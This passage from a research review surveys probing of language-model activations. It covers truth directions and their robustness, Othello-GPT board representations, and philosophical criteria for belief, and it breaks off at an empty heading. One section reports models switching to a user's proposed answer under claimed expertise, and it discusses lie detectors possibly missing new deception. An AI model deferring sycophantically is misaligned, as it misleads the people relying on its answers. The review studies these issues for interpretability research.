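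So the change seems to require both a request for a verdict and a cue to give it. A probe on the activations at "Answer:" may therefore be partly detecting the answer the model is about to give. If so, the probe's agreement with that answer is weaker evidence than it seems that the model's stated belief matches its internal representation.

### Rewording a statement or adding context

When an existing probe fails on new material, either the probe is bad or the model lacks the representation, and the test can't show which. Haller and colleagues avoided this problem by rewriting statements, then training and testing probes on the rewritten versions. They added typos and stray punctuation, translated the statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*. They measured how unusual the rewritten statements were using *perplexity*, which is higher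 when a model assigns a text a lower probability.

On the original true/false statements, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as the text became noisier and odder, and translation lowered it more than the translated text's perplexity would predict. The model's own probabilities for "true" and "false" deteriorated faster than the probes (a standardised slope of −0.64, against −0.43 for the linear probe), so rewording affected the model's answers more than its internal signal. Larger models were not reliably more robust. Across ten models, activations from the 70-billion-parameter Llama degraded fastest, and those from a 4-billion-parameter Gemma hardly degraded at all.

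Haller and colleagues take this to mean that the models' knowledge is shallow and tied to familiar phrasing. That may be too strong. A sentence full of typos is harder to read, and a model that can't make out a claim can't judge whether it is true. The researchers accept that some of their changes are artificial. Still, French and Spanish are ordinary languages, and a truth direction that works less well in translation is less general than its name suggests.

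Real statements also appear alongside other text. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, instructed four models to support or refute a claim, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. For each claim, they subtracted the activations that preceded the false response from those that preceded the true one, then measured the angle between the difference with the passage and the difference without it. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers and smallest in the middle layers (around layer 15 in the two larger models). After that, it either stabilized or grew again. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the passage agreed with it.

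The angle measures how context alters the difference between preparing to support a claim and preparing to refute it, which might not be a change in how the model represents truth at all. The true response to a claim is the same with and without the passage, so swapping the labels would reverse both arrows and leave the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues found that changes in the geometry had no consistent relation to changes in the probabilities of "True" and "False" in the output.

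How well a truth direction transfers also depends on where the falsehood appears in a conversation. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that truth directions transferred well between short conversations that ended on a lie, but poorly to longer ones where the lie came earlier.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

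A two-way probe must classify every sentence as true or false, including "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", where both places are invented. A low truth score for this sentence therefore doesn't show that the model represents it as false.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore built a probe with three classes: true, false and neither. It fits a separate direction for each class and uses every token in the sentence instead of only the last. Its cutoffs are set on held-out examples, so it can leave a statement unclassified when the evidence is weak. In sixteen open models, they found that the models do not represent truth and falsehood symmetrically, and that they carry a third signal distinct from both.

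The same probe can show how close the "neither" statements lie to the true ones. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained it to separate true statements from everything else. They then relabelled one group of "neither" statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its judgements changed. The activations stayed the same, so any change came from the labels. Relabelling invented statements like the one about Norminsk changed up to 40% of judgements, while relabelling statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", changed at most 8.2%.

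Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. On their account, Bikini Bottom appeared in the models' training data and is represented as a distinct kind of thing, while the models have no stable representation of the invented Norminsk. Two details of the data weaken this explanation. The 40% figure is for word definitions, where the relabelled group had 3,500 invented statements against about 2,450 fictional ones, so the probe had more changed labels to fit. The fictional names also had unusual letter patterns, while the invented ones resembled real names, which may have made the fictional statements easier to distinguish.

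### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Most of these tests use statements about the world. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, covered a wider range, with five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
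- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information", where "true" means generally recognised as ethical)

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a linear probe trained on any one of five types of statement worked well on the other four. One of the five types was fiction, which forms a group of its own in the experiments by Dies and colleagues. These results are compatible, because statements about Frodo can occupy their own region of the activation space while the same direction separates accurate from inaccurate statements about both Frodo and water.

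The probes failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. The first contained *sycophantic* answers, which go along with what the user believes. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note in which the user claimed expertise and proposed an answer. They compared cases where the model switched to the user's answer with cases where it kept its own. The second dataset put true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". The researchers counted the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods after this instruction.

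Neither result is clearly a failure to detect lying. A model that defers to someone with a PhD may have changed its estimate of the right answer, in which case a truth probe should find nothing wrong. In the role-play dataset, a true statement made in the role of a liar is a lie only under an unusual definition. But a probe that tracked literal truth would have ranked the statements in that dataset backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The actual AUROC was 0.55, so the probe was tracking neither literal truth nor the user's expectations, and the role-play instruction must have disturbed the signal.

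The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot seems to cause part of the problem with sycophancy. Ying and colleagues trained probes on every type of statement except the ethical one and tested them on the sycophantic answers. The AUROC was 0.74 in the untuned versions of two Llama models, but fell to 0.62 in the chat version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 in that of the 8-billion-parameter model.

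When the researchers trained a single probe on all the datasets, it performed well on every one, including the two where the other probes had failed.

### A shared direction or many?

Ying and colleagues infer from the joint probe that a general truth direction exists and that training on one type of statement is a poor way to find it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) had argued something similar, based on the finding that probes trained on a single dataset transferred badly while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred much better.

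The main evidence against a single truth direction is that directions fitted to different tasks are often almost perpendicular. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because probes with very different directions can still rank statements the same way. Suppose two probes have directions (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine of the angle between them, the usual measure of similarity, is −0.8, which suggests they are nearly opposite. But if the second activation hardly varies between statements, both probes in effect depend only on the first, and they will rank statements the same way. Ying and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each direction by how much the activations vary along it. The corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

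The joint probe's success is also weaker evidence for a single truth direction than it may seem, because a probe can succeed by combining unrelated signals. Suppose a model had two separate truth signals, with true and false statements about geography at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false statements about arithmetic at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe trained only on geography could not separate true arithmetic statements from false ones. A probe trained on both could use the direction (1, 1), which gives every true statement +1 and every false one −1, even though nothing in the model represents truth in general. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 activations per token at each layer, more than enough to combine a few separate signals in this way.

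Ying and colleagues separated a general truth direction in the 8-billion-parameter Llama from directions that worked for only one type of statement. They then pushed the model's activations along each direction while it chose between right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most of the specific directions shifted the log probabilities slightly towards the right answer (+0.05 on average), while the general one shifted them slightly towards the wrong answer (−0.07). To explain this, they suggest that the model may use only the specific signals, and that the general direction may be a sum of them that a probe can detect but the model does not use.

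Transfer to a type of statement that was absent from training is stronger evidence for a shared truth direction, because the probe can't have succeeded by combining a separate signal for each type. Probes trained on sums transferred to statements about cities, and probes trained on definitions transferred to fiction. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, intervening along a direction learned from statements about cities changed how the model labelled Spanish translations. So there is good reason to believe in a shared direction for plain statements that a model can check in one or two steps. It does not extend reliably to counting or to answers given under social pressure, and rewording a statement can weaken the signal itself.

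Ying and colleagues recommend training lie detectors on the most varied data available, but warn that the detectors could still miss a new kind of deception.

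## What do the Othello experiments show about internal world models?

A truth probe gives one score per statement, and people have to decide which statements are true. A model trained on a board game allows a much fuller comparison, because a short program can compute the exact position after every move. Researchers can then compare the real board, the board that probes decode from the model's activations, and the model's output. Much of this work uses Othello.

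### Working out the board from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, with columns A to H and rows 1 to 8. It starts with white discs on D4 and E5 and black discs on D5 and E4, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that a straight line of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A player who can't trap any discs has to pass. Whoever has more discs at the end wins.

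Suppose black opens with D3. The white disc on D4 now lies between black discs on D3 and D5, so it turns black. White's legal replies are C3, C5 and E3. A program that recorded the new disc on D3 but left D4 white would wrongly allow D2, D6 and F4 and rule out C3.

If white replies C3 and black then plays C4, D4 turns white and then black again. It changes colour on all three moves, although nobody plays there. Anyone who sees only the list "D3, C3, C4" has to work out the colour of D4 from the rules and the order of play.

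In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists like this. Their model, Othello-GPT, has 8 layers and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (the four central squares are full from the start). It learned to predict the next move from 20 million games of random legal play. The training data didn't include the rules, a picture of the board or the fact that D3 is next to D4.

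After training, the move Othello-GPT rated most probable was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. Memorising games can't explain this accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that begin with one particular opening move, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

### Reading the board and editing it

To look for a board inside the model, Li and colleagues trained one probe per square to classify it as black, white or empty from the activations at the latest move. Linear probes did poorly. Even at the best layer they were wrong 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% for linear probes on an untrained network. (Some of any Othello probe's score comes from simple summaries of the moves, such as which squares players have used.)

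A nonlinear probe (a small neural network) predicted the board with an error rate of only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on the untrained network. Both networks' activations contain traces of the move list, so the gap shows that the probe was not just computing the board from those traces.

The researchers then tested whether the model uses this board. They kept the trained probe fixed and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's prediction for one square changed. They repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards, because later layers would otherwise restore information about the original board.

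After the opening move D3, changing D4 from black to white would change the legal replies from C3, C5 and E3 to C5, D2, D6, E3 and F4. If the model uses the edited board, its predictions should switch to the new list. No legal game leads to this board, because D3 is a legal opening only if it flips D4. Half of the 2,000 test cases used unreachable boards like this one, so the model could not have learned the right moves for them by seeing those positions in training.

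The predictions closely matched the legal moves on the edited boards. They averaged 0.12 errors per case on reachable boards and 0.06 on unreachable ones, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. The pre-edit predictions would have averaged 2.68 and 2.59 errors against the same boards.

The Othello edits are stronger evidence than most interventions on truth directions. In Marks and Tegmark's experiment, the answer could only move towards TRUE or FALSE, and a direction fitted to plausible text also moved it. An edit to the model's representation of square D4 has to add some legal moves and remove others, at squares that the rules of Othello determine. A direction only loosely related to D4 would be unlikely to do that.

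### "Mine" and "yours"

The linear probes failed because the researchers had labelled the squares by disc colour, black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the model instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The simplified example below uses two invented activations, one for who owns the disc on D4 and one for whose turn it is.

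| Player to move | Disc on D4 | Ownership | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | black | +1 | +1 |
| black | white | −1 | +1 |
| white | black | −1 | −1 |
| white | white | +1 | −1 |

If we plot the four rows as points, the two black discs are at opposite corners of a square and the two white discs are at the other corners. No straight line separates black from white, so a linear probe can't tell the two colors apart. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply the two numbers, which gives +1 for black and −1 for white. To tell whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", though, a probe needs only the ownership number.

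Linear probes with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with 75% for "black", "white" and "empty". Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board more simply, turning a disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per case, about the same as the earlier method, while removing a disc left 0.02. Some of the model's attention heads also attend only to one player's moves, alternating between odd and even turns, which would be a natural way to compute which player owns each disc.

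A linear probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong labels, even when the information is present and easy to read. Truth probes can fail for the same reason, because the sign of a model's polarity signal depends on whether the sentence contains "not", much as the sign of the ownership signal in Othello depends on whose turn it is.

### The parallel with statements and beliefs

In these experiments, the predicted move stands for the stated belief, and the board that the probes decode stands for the internal representation. Researchers know the true board exactly, but they almost never have such exact ground truth for a chatbot. The training games also contain no illegal moves, so there is no gap between what is true and what people commonly say.

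When the model predicts an illegal move, the board decoded by the probe can help explain the error. If that board is wrong and the move would be legal on it, the prediction seems to follow from a mistaken representation of the game. If the board is right, either the model made an error in getting from the board to a move, or the probe read information that the model did not use. Editing the model's internal board deliberately creates the first case.

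Othello-GPT is only a partial parallel to a language model that states beliefs, because it makes no claims in words. When it gives C3 a high probability, it is predicting that C3 is likely to come next in a random legal game. This implies that C3 is legal only because of how Li and colleagues built the training data. Different boards can also have the same legal moves, so even perfect predictions leave much of the board unspecified. Most importantly, Othello-GPT has no instructions to follow, no user to please and no reason to mislead anyone. The experiments can show that a model trained only on sequences can build and use a detailed internal representation, but not what happens to that representation when a model lies, or how well models track situations described in ordinary prose.

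### Does the model only follow local rules?

The model might get most moves right by using many rules that each cover a few squares and usually agree with one another, without treating the board as a whole. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example that earlier researchers found in a single neuron of a multi-layer perceptron. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This can't always be right, because A4 might have trapped discs only in some other direction, in which case B4 and C4 should stay as they were.

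Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activity from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In one late layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Some of these neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a particular move legal.

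The researchers then switched off the neurons for one such pattern. If those neurons implement the rule, the move should become less probable when that pattern makes it legal and stay about as probable when a different line of discs does. For squares outside the central 16, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions with the matching pattern and 8% of those with a different one. The neurons clearly matter, but in most positions with the matching pattern the probability did not fall that far, so other parts of the network must also support the move. Singh and colleagues say that their trees do not capture some of the model's mechanisms, and mention other work on a circuit for flipping discs that does not follow rules of this kind.

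These late-layer rules take the state of the board as input, so they aren't evidence against an internal board. A neuron that responds when one square is empty, the next is "theirs" and the one after is "mine" depends on information about all three squares. The trees worked about as well when the researchers gave them the board read from the model's activations instead of the real one. The objection is stronger for the earlier layers, where rules like the one for A4 seem to help construct the board and a patchwork of rules could leave errors.

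Late in the game, the model may not need the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer at which probes could read the full board correctly with the first layer at which the model's predicted moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. The same happened when the probes had to read only the discs that make each move legal. With few empty squares left, a shortcut such as "empty and surrounded by my discs" may be enough. Yet editing the model's internal board after move 30 still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors per case against 1.99 without the edit. The model seems to use both the board and some shortcuts.

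Beckmann and Queloz expect language models in general to contain this kind of mixture. They argue that researchers should ask which mechanisms carry out a given task, since simple rules of thumb can exist alongside more unified representations in the same network. Such a mixture seems to describe Othello-GPT better than either "it has a world model" or "it has only rules".

There is also evidence that the model's representation of the board has an overall structure. Standard linear probes treat it as 192 separate directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector for each square and one for each state, and combines them to test claims such as "D4 is mine". It reached 99% accuracy with little more than half as many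 parameters. Its square vectors were arranged roughly by row and column, although nothing in the training required that. When Lee and colleagues used the probe to edit the model's representation, they produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. This shows that the model represents the squares in a shared format, but it might still work out their states using a patchwork of local rules.

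### Testing whether the world model is coherent

A high rate of legal moves doesn't show that a model represents the board. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players keep dropping discs until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

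They therefore proposed two tests that look further ahead. The *compression* test uses two lists of moves that lead to the same position. In Othello, "D3, C3, C4" and "C4, C3, D3" produce the same board with white to move, so a model that tracks the board should allow the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test uses two different positions and checks whether the model identifies continuations that are legal in one but not the other. In both tests, the model "allows" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above a cutoff, usually 1%.

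Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two models from the original Othello study, one trained on random games and the other on games from human championships. They also had the models play whole games while replacing some of the models' moves with random legal ones, which they call detours.

| Training games | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid games, no detours | Valid games, 1% detours | Valid games, 10% detours |
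|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The model trained on random games did almost perfectly, while the championship model failed badly. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) suggest that the championship model was probably memorising patterns in the move lists. Its compression score may exaggerate the problem. Treating two routes to the same board differently can help a model predict expert play, since the route gives information about the players. The model may also give a legal but foolish move a probability below the cutoff. But neither point explains why a few unexpected legal moves led it to play illegal ones. The championship model was also trained on far fewer games (about 110,000, against 20 million), so the comparison doesn't show whether the number of games or the style of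 play made the difference.

The same study's models of taxi journeys in Manhattan gave the most worrying result for anyone who relies on probes. One model, trained on lists of turns along shortest routes, almost always predicted a possible next turn, and a linear probe could read the current intersection correctly 91% of the time. But the model's compression score was only 0.10. The street map that the researchers reconstructed from a similar model's routes contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. A probe can evidently recover the current state even when the model treats that state inconsistently.

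*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa, Chang and colleagues, uses a harder test. The researchers randomly labelled each possible Othello board 0 or 1, gave models a small amount of training on these labels, and tested how the models labelled new games. If a model organises what it learns around the board, it should give the same label to any two games that reach the same position. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A model with no earlier training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello first had not helped.

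The models seemed to group boards by their legal moves. After further training to output the full board, one model often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense because its original training rewarded only correct next moves.

These results are compatible with the success of the linear probes, because a network can represent the board in its activations without using that representation when it learns a new task. Random labels for whole boards are also unusually hard to learn. A representation that makes "D4 is mine" easy to read does not make it easy to look up an arbitrary label for a combination of 64 squares. The models may also have been weaker than the original Othello-GPT. Vafa and colleagues say in one place that their models' top predictions were legal about 90% of the time and in another that they were legal nearly 100%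 of the time, while Li and colleagues reported 99.99%.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the claim that these models learn a board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, they trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. This makes it less likely that the original result was specific to one network, but it does not answer the objection about coherence.

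### Changing the rules and breaking them

A model trained on two games might represent two separate boards if it learned only a separate set of local rules for each game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested this in *MetaOthello* with variants of Othello. In one, only the outermost trapped discs change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a move is legal if it is next to one of the player's own discs. The researchers trained transformers on mixtures of two games, then used a probe trained on one game to edit the model's internal board while it played the other. This worked almost as well as using a probe trained on the game being played.

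They also scrambled the vocabulary, so that the same square had a different token in each of two otherwise identical games. The directions for the two boards looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.03. But a single rotation of the activation space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The networks had learned essentially the same board twice, in different orientations. This is good evidence that the representation reflects the structure of the game, and not just which tokens tend to occur together.

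Mixing games also creates a problem that ordinary Othello lacks. A list of moves can be legal under both sets of rules but lead to a different board under each, so the probe has no single true board to match. The best prediction is then a weighted mixture of the moves legal in each game. Chawla and colleagues found a signal in the middle layers for which game is being played, and by changing it they could control which rules the model applied to an ambiguous list. Reading off a single board from a model that is uncertain in this way would leave out part of what it represents.

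Even in the standard game, Othello-GPT doesn't follow the rules perfectly. Cao and colleagues sorted illegal moves into three types: moves onto an occupied square, moves onto an empty square that trap nothing, and moves that only the opponent could legally make. The total probability that the model gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. The original study reported an error rate of 0.01%, but it counted only the single most probable move.

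Linear probes on the activations could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three types of violation apart. The researchers then tried to detect violations without labels, by measuring how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and looking for a change around the suspect move. This gave an AUROC of about 0.68, which rose to about 0.75 when they first used a sparse autoencoder to re-express the activations as a small number of active features. That is better than chance, but the method would miss many violations or raise many false alarms.

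Illegal predictions rise in the same part of the game where Nanda and colleagues found that probes read the board less accurately. The model's representation of the board may be getting less accurate, or it may still be correct while the model's late-game shortcuts fail. Comparing the probed board with the real one at each illegal prediction could help distinguish these explanations.

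## When does a successful probe show what the model itself believes?

Suppose a probe reads Othello-GPT's activations and correctly labels the disc on D4 as "mine". This shows that the information is *decodable*. It doesn't show that the model *computed* who owns D4, because the list of moves may be enough to infer that. It also doesn't show that the model *uses* the information to predict the next move. We would want evidence for all three, and probably more, before saying that a model believes something.

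### Did the probe do the work?

Activations carry a lot of raw information about the text that produced them. A powerful enough probe, with enough training data, could itself compute the answer from that information. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

Hewitt and Liang's probes read the activations of ELMo, an early language model, and labelled each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the *control task*, they randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech labels, so "cat" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. Because these labels are random, a probe has to memorise which word got which. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

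A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was about as accurate as the linear probe on the real labels but much better at memorising the random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy on the real labels.

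For a truth probe, a similar control would be to give each city a random label and test the probe on new sentences about the same cities.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because fixing one random label per word makes the task fairly trivial, whereas in real language the same word can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the probes used activations from an untrained network. The control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity is a warning sign but doesn't measure how much the probe contributed by itself.

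### Did the input give the answer away?

Even a probe that memorises nothing can score well if simple features of the input predict the answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measures this with two reference points. The *floor* is the best score that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without any access to the model. The *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is:

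(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, Garg's description of the input recorded whether anyone had played on a square, which player and how many moves ago, but left out flips. After the moves D3, C3 and C4, ignoring flips gives the correct state of every square except D4. Over whole games, a classifier using this description labelled 81% of squares correctly as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", but only 65% of occupied squares, which are harder than empty ones. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board.

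A linear probe on the activations scored 0.986, closing about 0.93 of the gap between 0.81 and a perfect score of 1 (0.176 / 0.19). Garg reports 0.92, from unrounded figures. Since the description contained everything but the flips, this is good evidence that the model represents the flips' effects.

With the "black", "white" and "empty" labels, the linear probe scored 0.74, below the floor of 0.80 set by a classifier with no access to the model. Garg also trained linear probes on the description and the activations together. Adding the activations raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.99 for "mine" and "theirs", but left it at 0.77 for "black" and "white".

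| What the probe predicts | Floor | Probe score | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello: mine/theirs/empty, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.92 |
| Othello: black/white/empty, nonlinear probe | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Othello: black/white/empty, linear probe | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Truth: number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Truth: cities and their negations to negated translations | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

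The 0.45 for the nonlinear probe is probably too low, because Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original study by Li and colleagues. Their nonlinear probe was right 98.3% of the time, which would recover about 0.9 of the headroom against the same floor.

For truth probes, the baseline is a classifier that sees only which words and short strings of letters a statement contains. It did little better than guessing on most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, but scored 0.99 and 0.97 on their two sets of number comparisons. This is possible because a statement of the form "x is larger than y" is probably false if it contains the words "than ninety". A probe trained and tested on these statements could therefore score almost perfectly without showing that the model represents truth.

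Transfer is a much better test, because hints about numbers don't help with Spanish vocabulary. A text classifier trained on both sets of comparisons scored 0.49 on the translations, while Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 0.97. With a ceiling of 1, the share of headroom recovered is (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 0.94, so their main result comfortably passes this check.

A classifier trained only on "larger than" statements can learn that a big first number means "true", and it will then get "smaller than" statements backwards. Garg's text classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The truth probe on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 got only 7% of them right, so it may have learned something similar. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model got 55% right.

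The method is less useful when a classifier that sees only the text is already almost perfectly accurate. Earlier researchers trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg's classifier reached 0.92 to 0.98 from the wording of the conversations alone. Two language models, one of them Llama-2-Chat itself, had written those conversations to display the same traits. The model might still form an internal representation of its user, but we can't tell from these conversations whether it does.

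The floor also depends on what the researcher puts into the description. For Othello, the floor was 0.62 when the description included only the square's position and the move number. A description that included rough guesses about flips would raise it above 0.81. A score well above a reasonable floor is evidence that the model added information, either computed or recalled from training. Garg says this comparison doesn't test whether the model uses that information.

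### Does the model use what it represents?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (*Probing the Probing Paradigm*, 2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, all the sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on the same amount of mixed-tense text. Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word embeddings. When the same type of network started with random embeddings, tense probes were about 61% accurate, where guessing gives 50%.

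Language models learn from varied text, so we should expect them to represent many things that play no part in a given answer. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes could read how expert the model's audience was. Steering the activations along that probe's direction had no effect on the output, although steering along other probes' directions changed it as predicted. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to give one of about 50 possible values. When it answered incorrectly, a probe on the last layer could still find the correct value 73.9% of the time in one setting, 37 times the rate of guessing.

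If changing a model's activations along a probe's direction doesn't affect its output, this is only limited evidence that the model doesn't use the information, since it may use the same information along a direction the probe missed. An effect on the output can also mislead. Marks and Tegmark found that a direction fitted to the plausibility of text, rather than its truth, changed their model's true-or-false judgments. The board edits in Othello-GPT are less open to this doubt because they are more specific.

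### Four criteria for belief

A model that uses information about a disc does not necessarily believe a claim. Economists and decision theorists usually infer people's beliefs from their choices. For example, they can ask a forecaster to announce a probability *x*, then pay 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure the claim is true expects to earn 79 cents by announcing 70%, but only 70 cents by announcing 100%, so they have a financial reason to report their belief honestly.

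A language model can't receive money and might not care about it if it could, so financial incentives may not reveal its beliefs. But researchers can read and edit its activations, which they can't easily do with a person's brain activity. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking for beliefs inside the model. Their criteria for a belief representation are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Their earlier work showed truth probes failing on negations.

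*Accuracy* means that the probe's readings are mostly true on claims that the model ought to know. We attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and if a model's representations of geography were mostly wrong, they could hardly explain why it answers geography questions well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that we can't interpret a stranger without assuming that most of their beliefs are true. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, which excludes questions like whether humans have free will. The true claims on settled questions are largely the same ones that are easy to verify online and that most Westerners believe, so a probe might be tracking either of those properties instead of truth.

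*Coherence* means that the readings are consistent with each other. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a claim and its negation should get opposite readings. If the readings changed with the phrasing, we couldn't say what the model takes the world to be like. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the two claims should still get opposite readings. Coherence alone is too weak a test, because the opinions of a simulated person can be just as coherent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues raised this problem for CCS.

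*Uniformity* means that one way of reading the activations works across topics. This matters because people want a belief probe for questions they can't answer themselves, and it will work on those questions only if the model represents truth in the same way as on the topics used to train the probe. A model that represented truth differently for each topic might have beliefs in some sense, but we would have no general way to find them. If a direction points toward truth on one topic and toward falsehood on another, Herrmann and Levinstein count that as two ways of reading the activations, even though the line is the same.

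*Use* means that the model relies on the representation when it produces its output, in a way appropriate to a belief. In their example, a researcher pushes the model's representation of the claim "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", then asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If the model chooses the newspaper, that is evidence of use. This test is more demanding than asking for TRUE or FALSE, because the changed belief has to affect the answer to a question that doesn't mention truth.

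Use is also the hardest of the four criteria to test. If a researcher edits the word "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are" because the verb must agree with its subject. No such rule exists for beliefs, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. An honest speaker and a deceiver both benefit from knowing the truth, but they give opposite answers.

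### How models do on the criteria

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of individual attention heads (the units that make up each attention layer).

Large models did well on accuracy but only moderately on coherence. Pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which is evidence of use. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across topics, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as evidence of uniformity. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which defines a mental state by the role it plays.

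The uniformity result calls for some caution because a probe trained on many topics can succeed by adding up unrelated signals. Moderate coherence also counts somewhat against calling these states beliefs, though people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that matching internal features to beliefs and desires is too fragile unless researchers ground it in behaviour. They differ from Herrmann and Levinstein partly in emphasis, since the umbrella test ends with the model's behaviour. But Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can recover stable beliefs from behaviour alone.

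### Correct answers or favoured answers?

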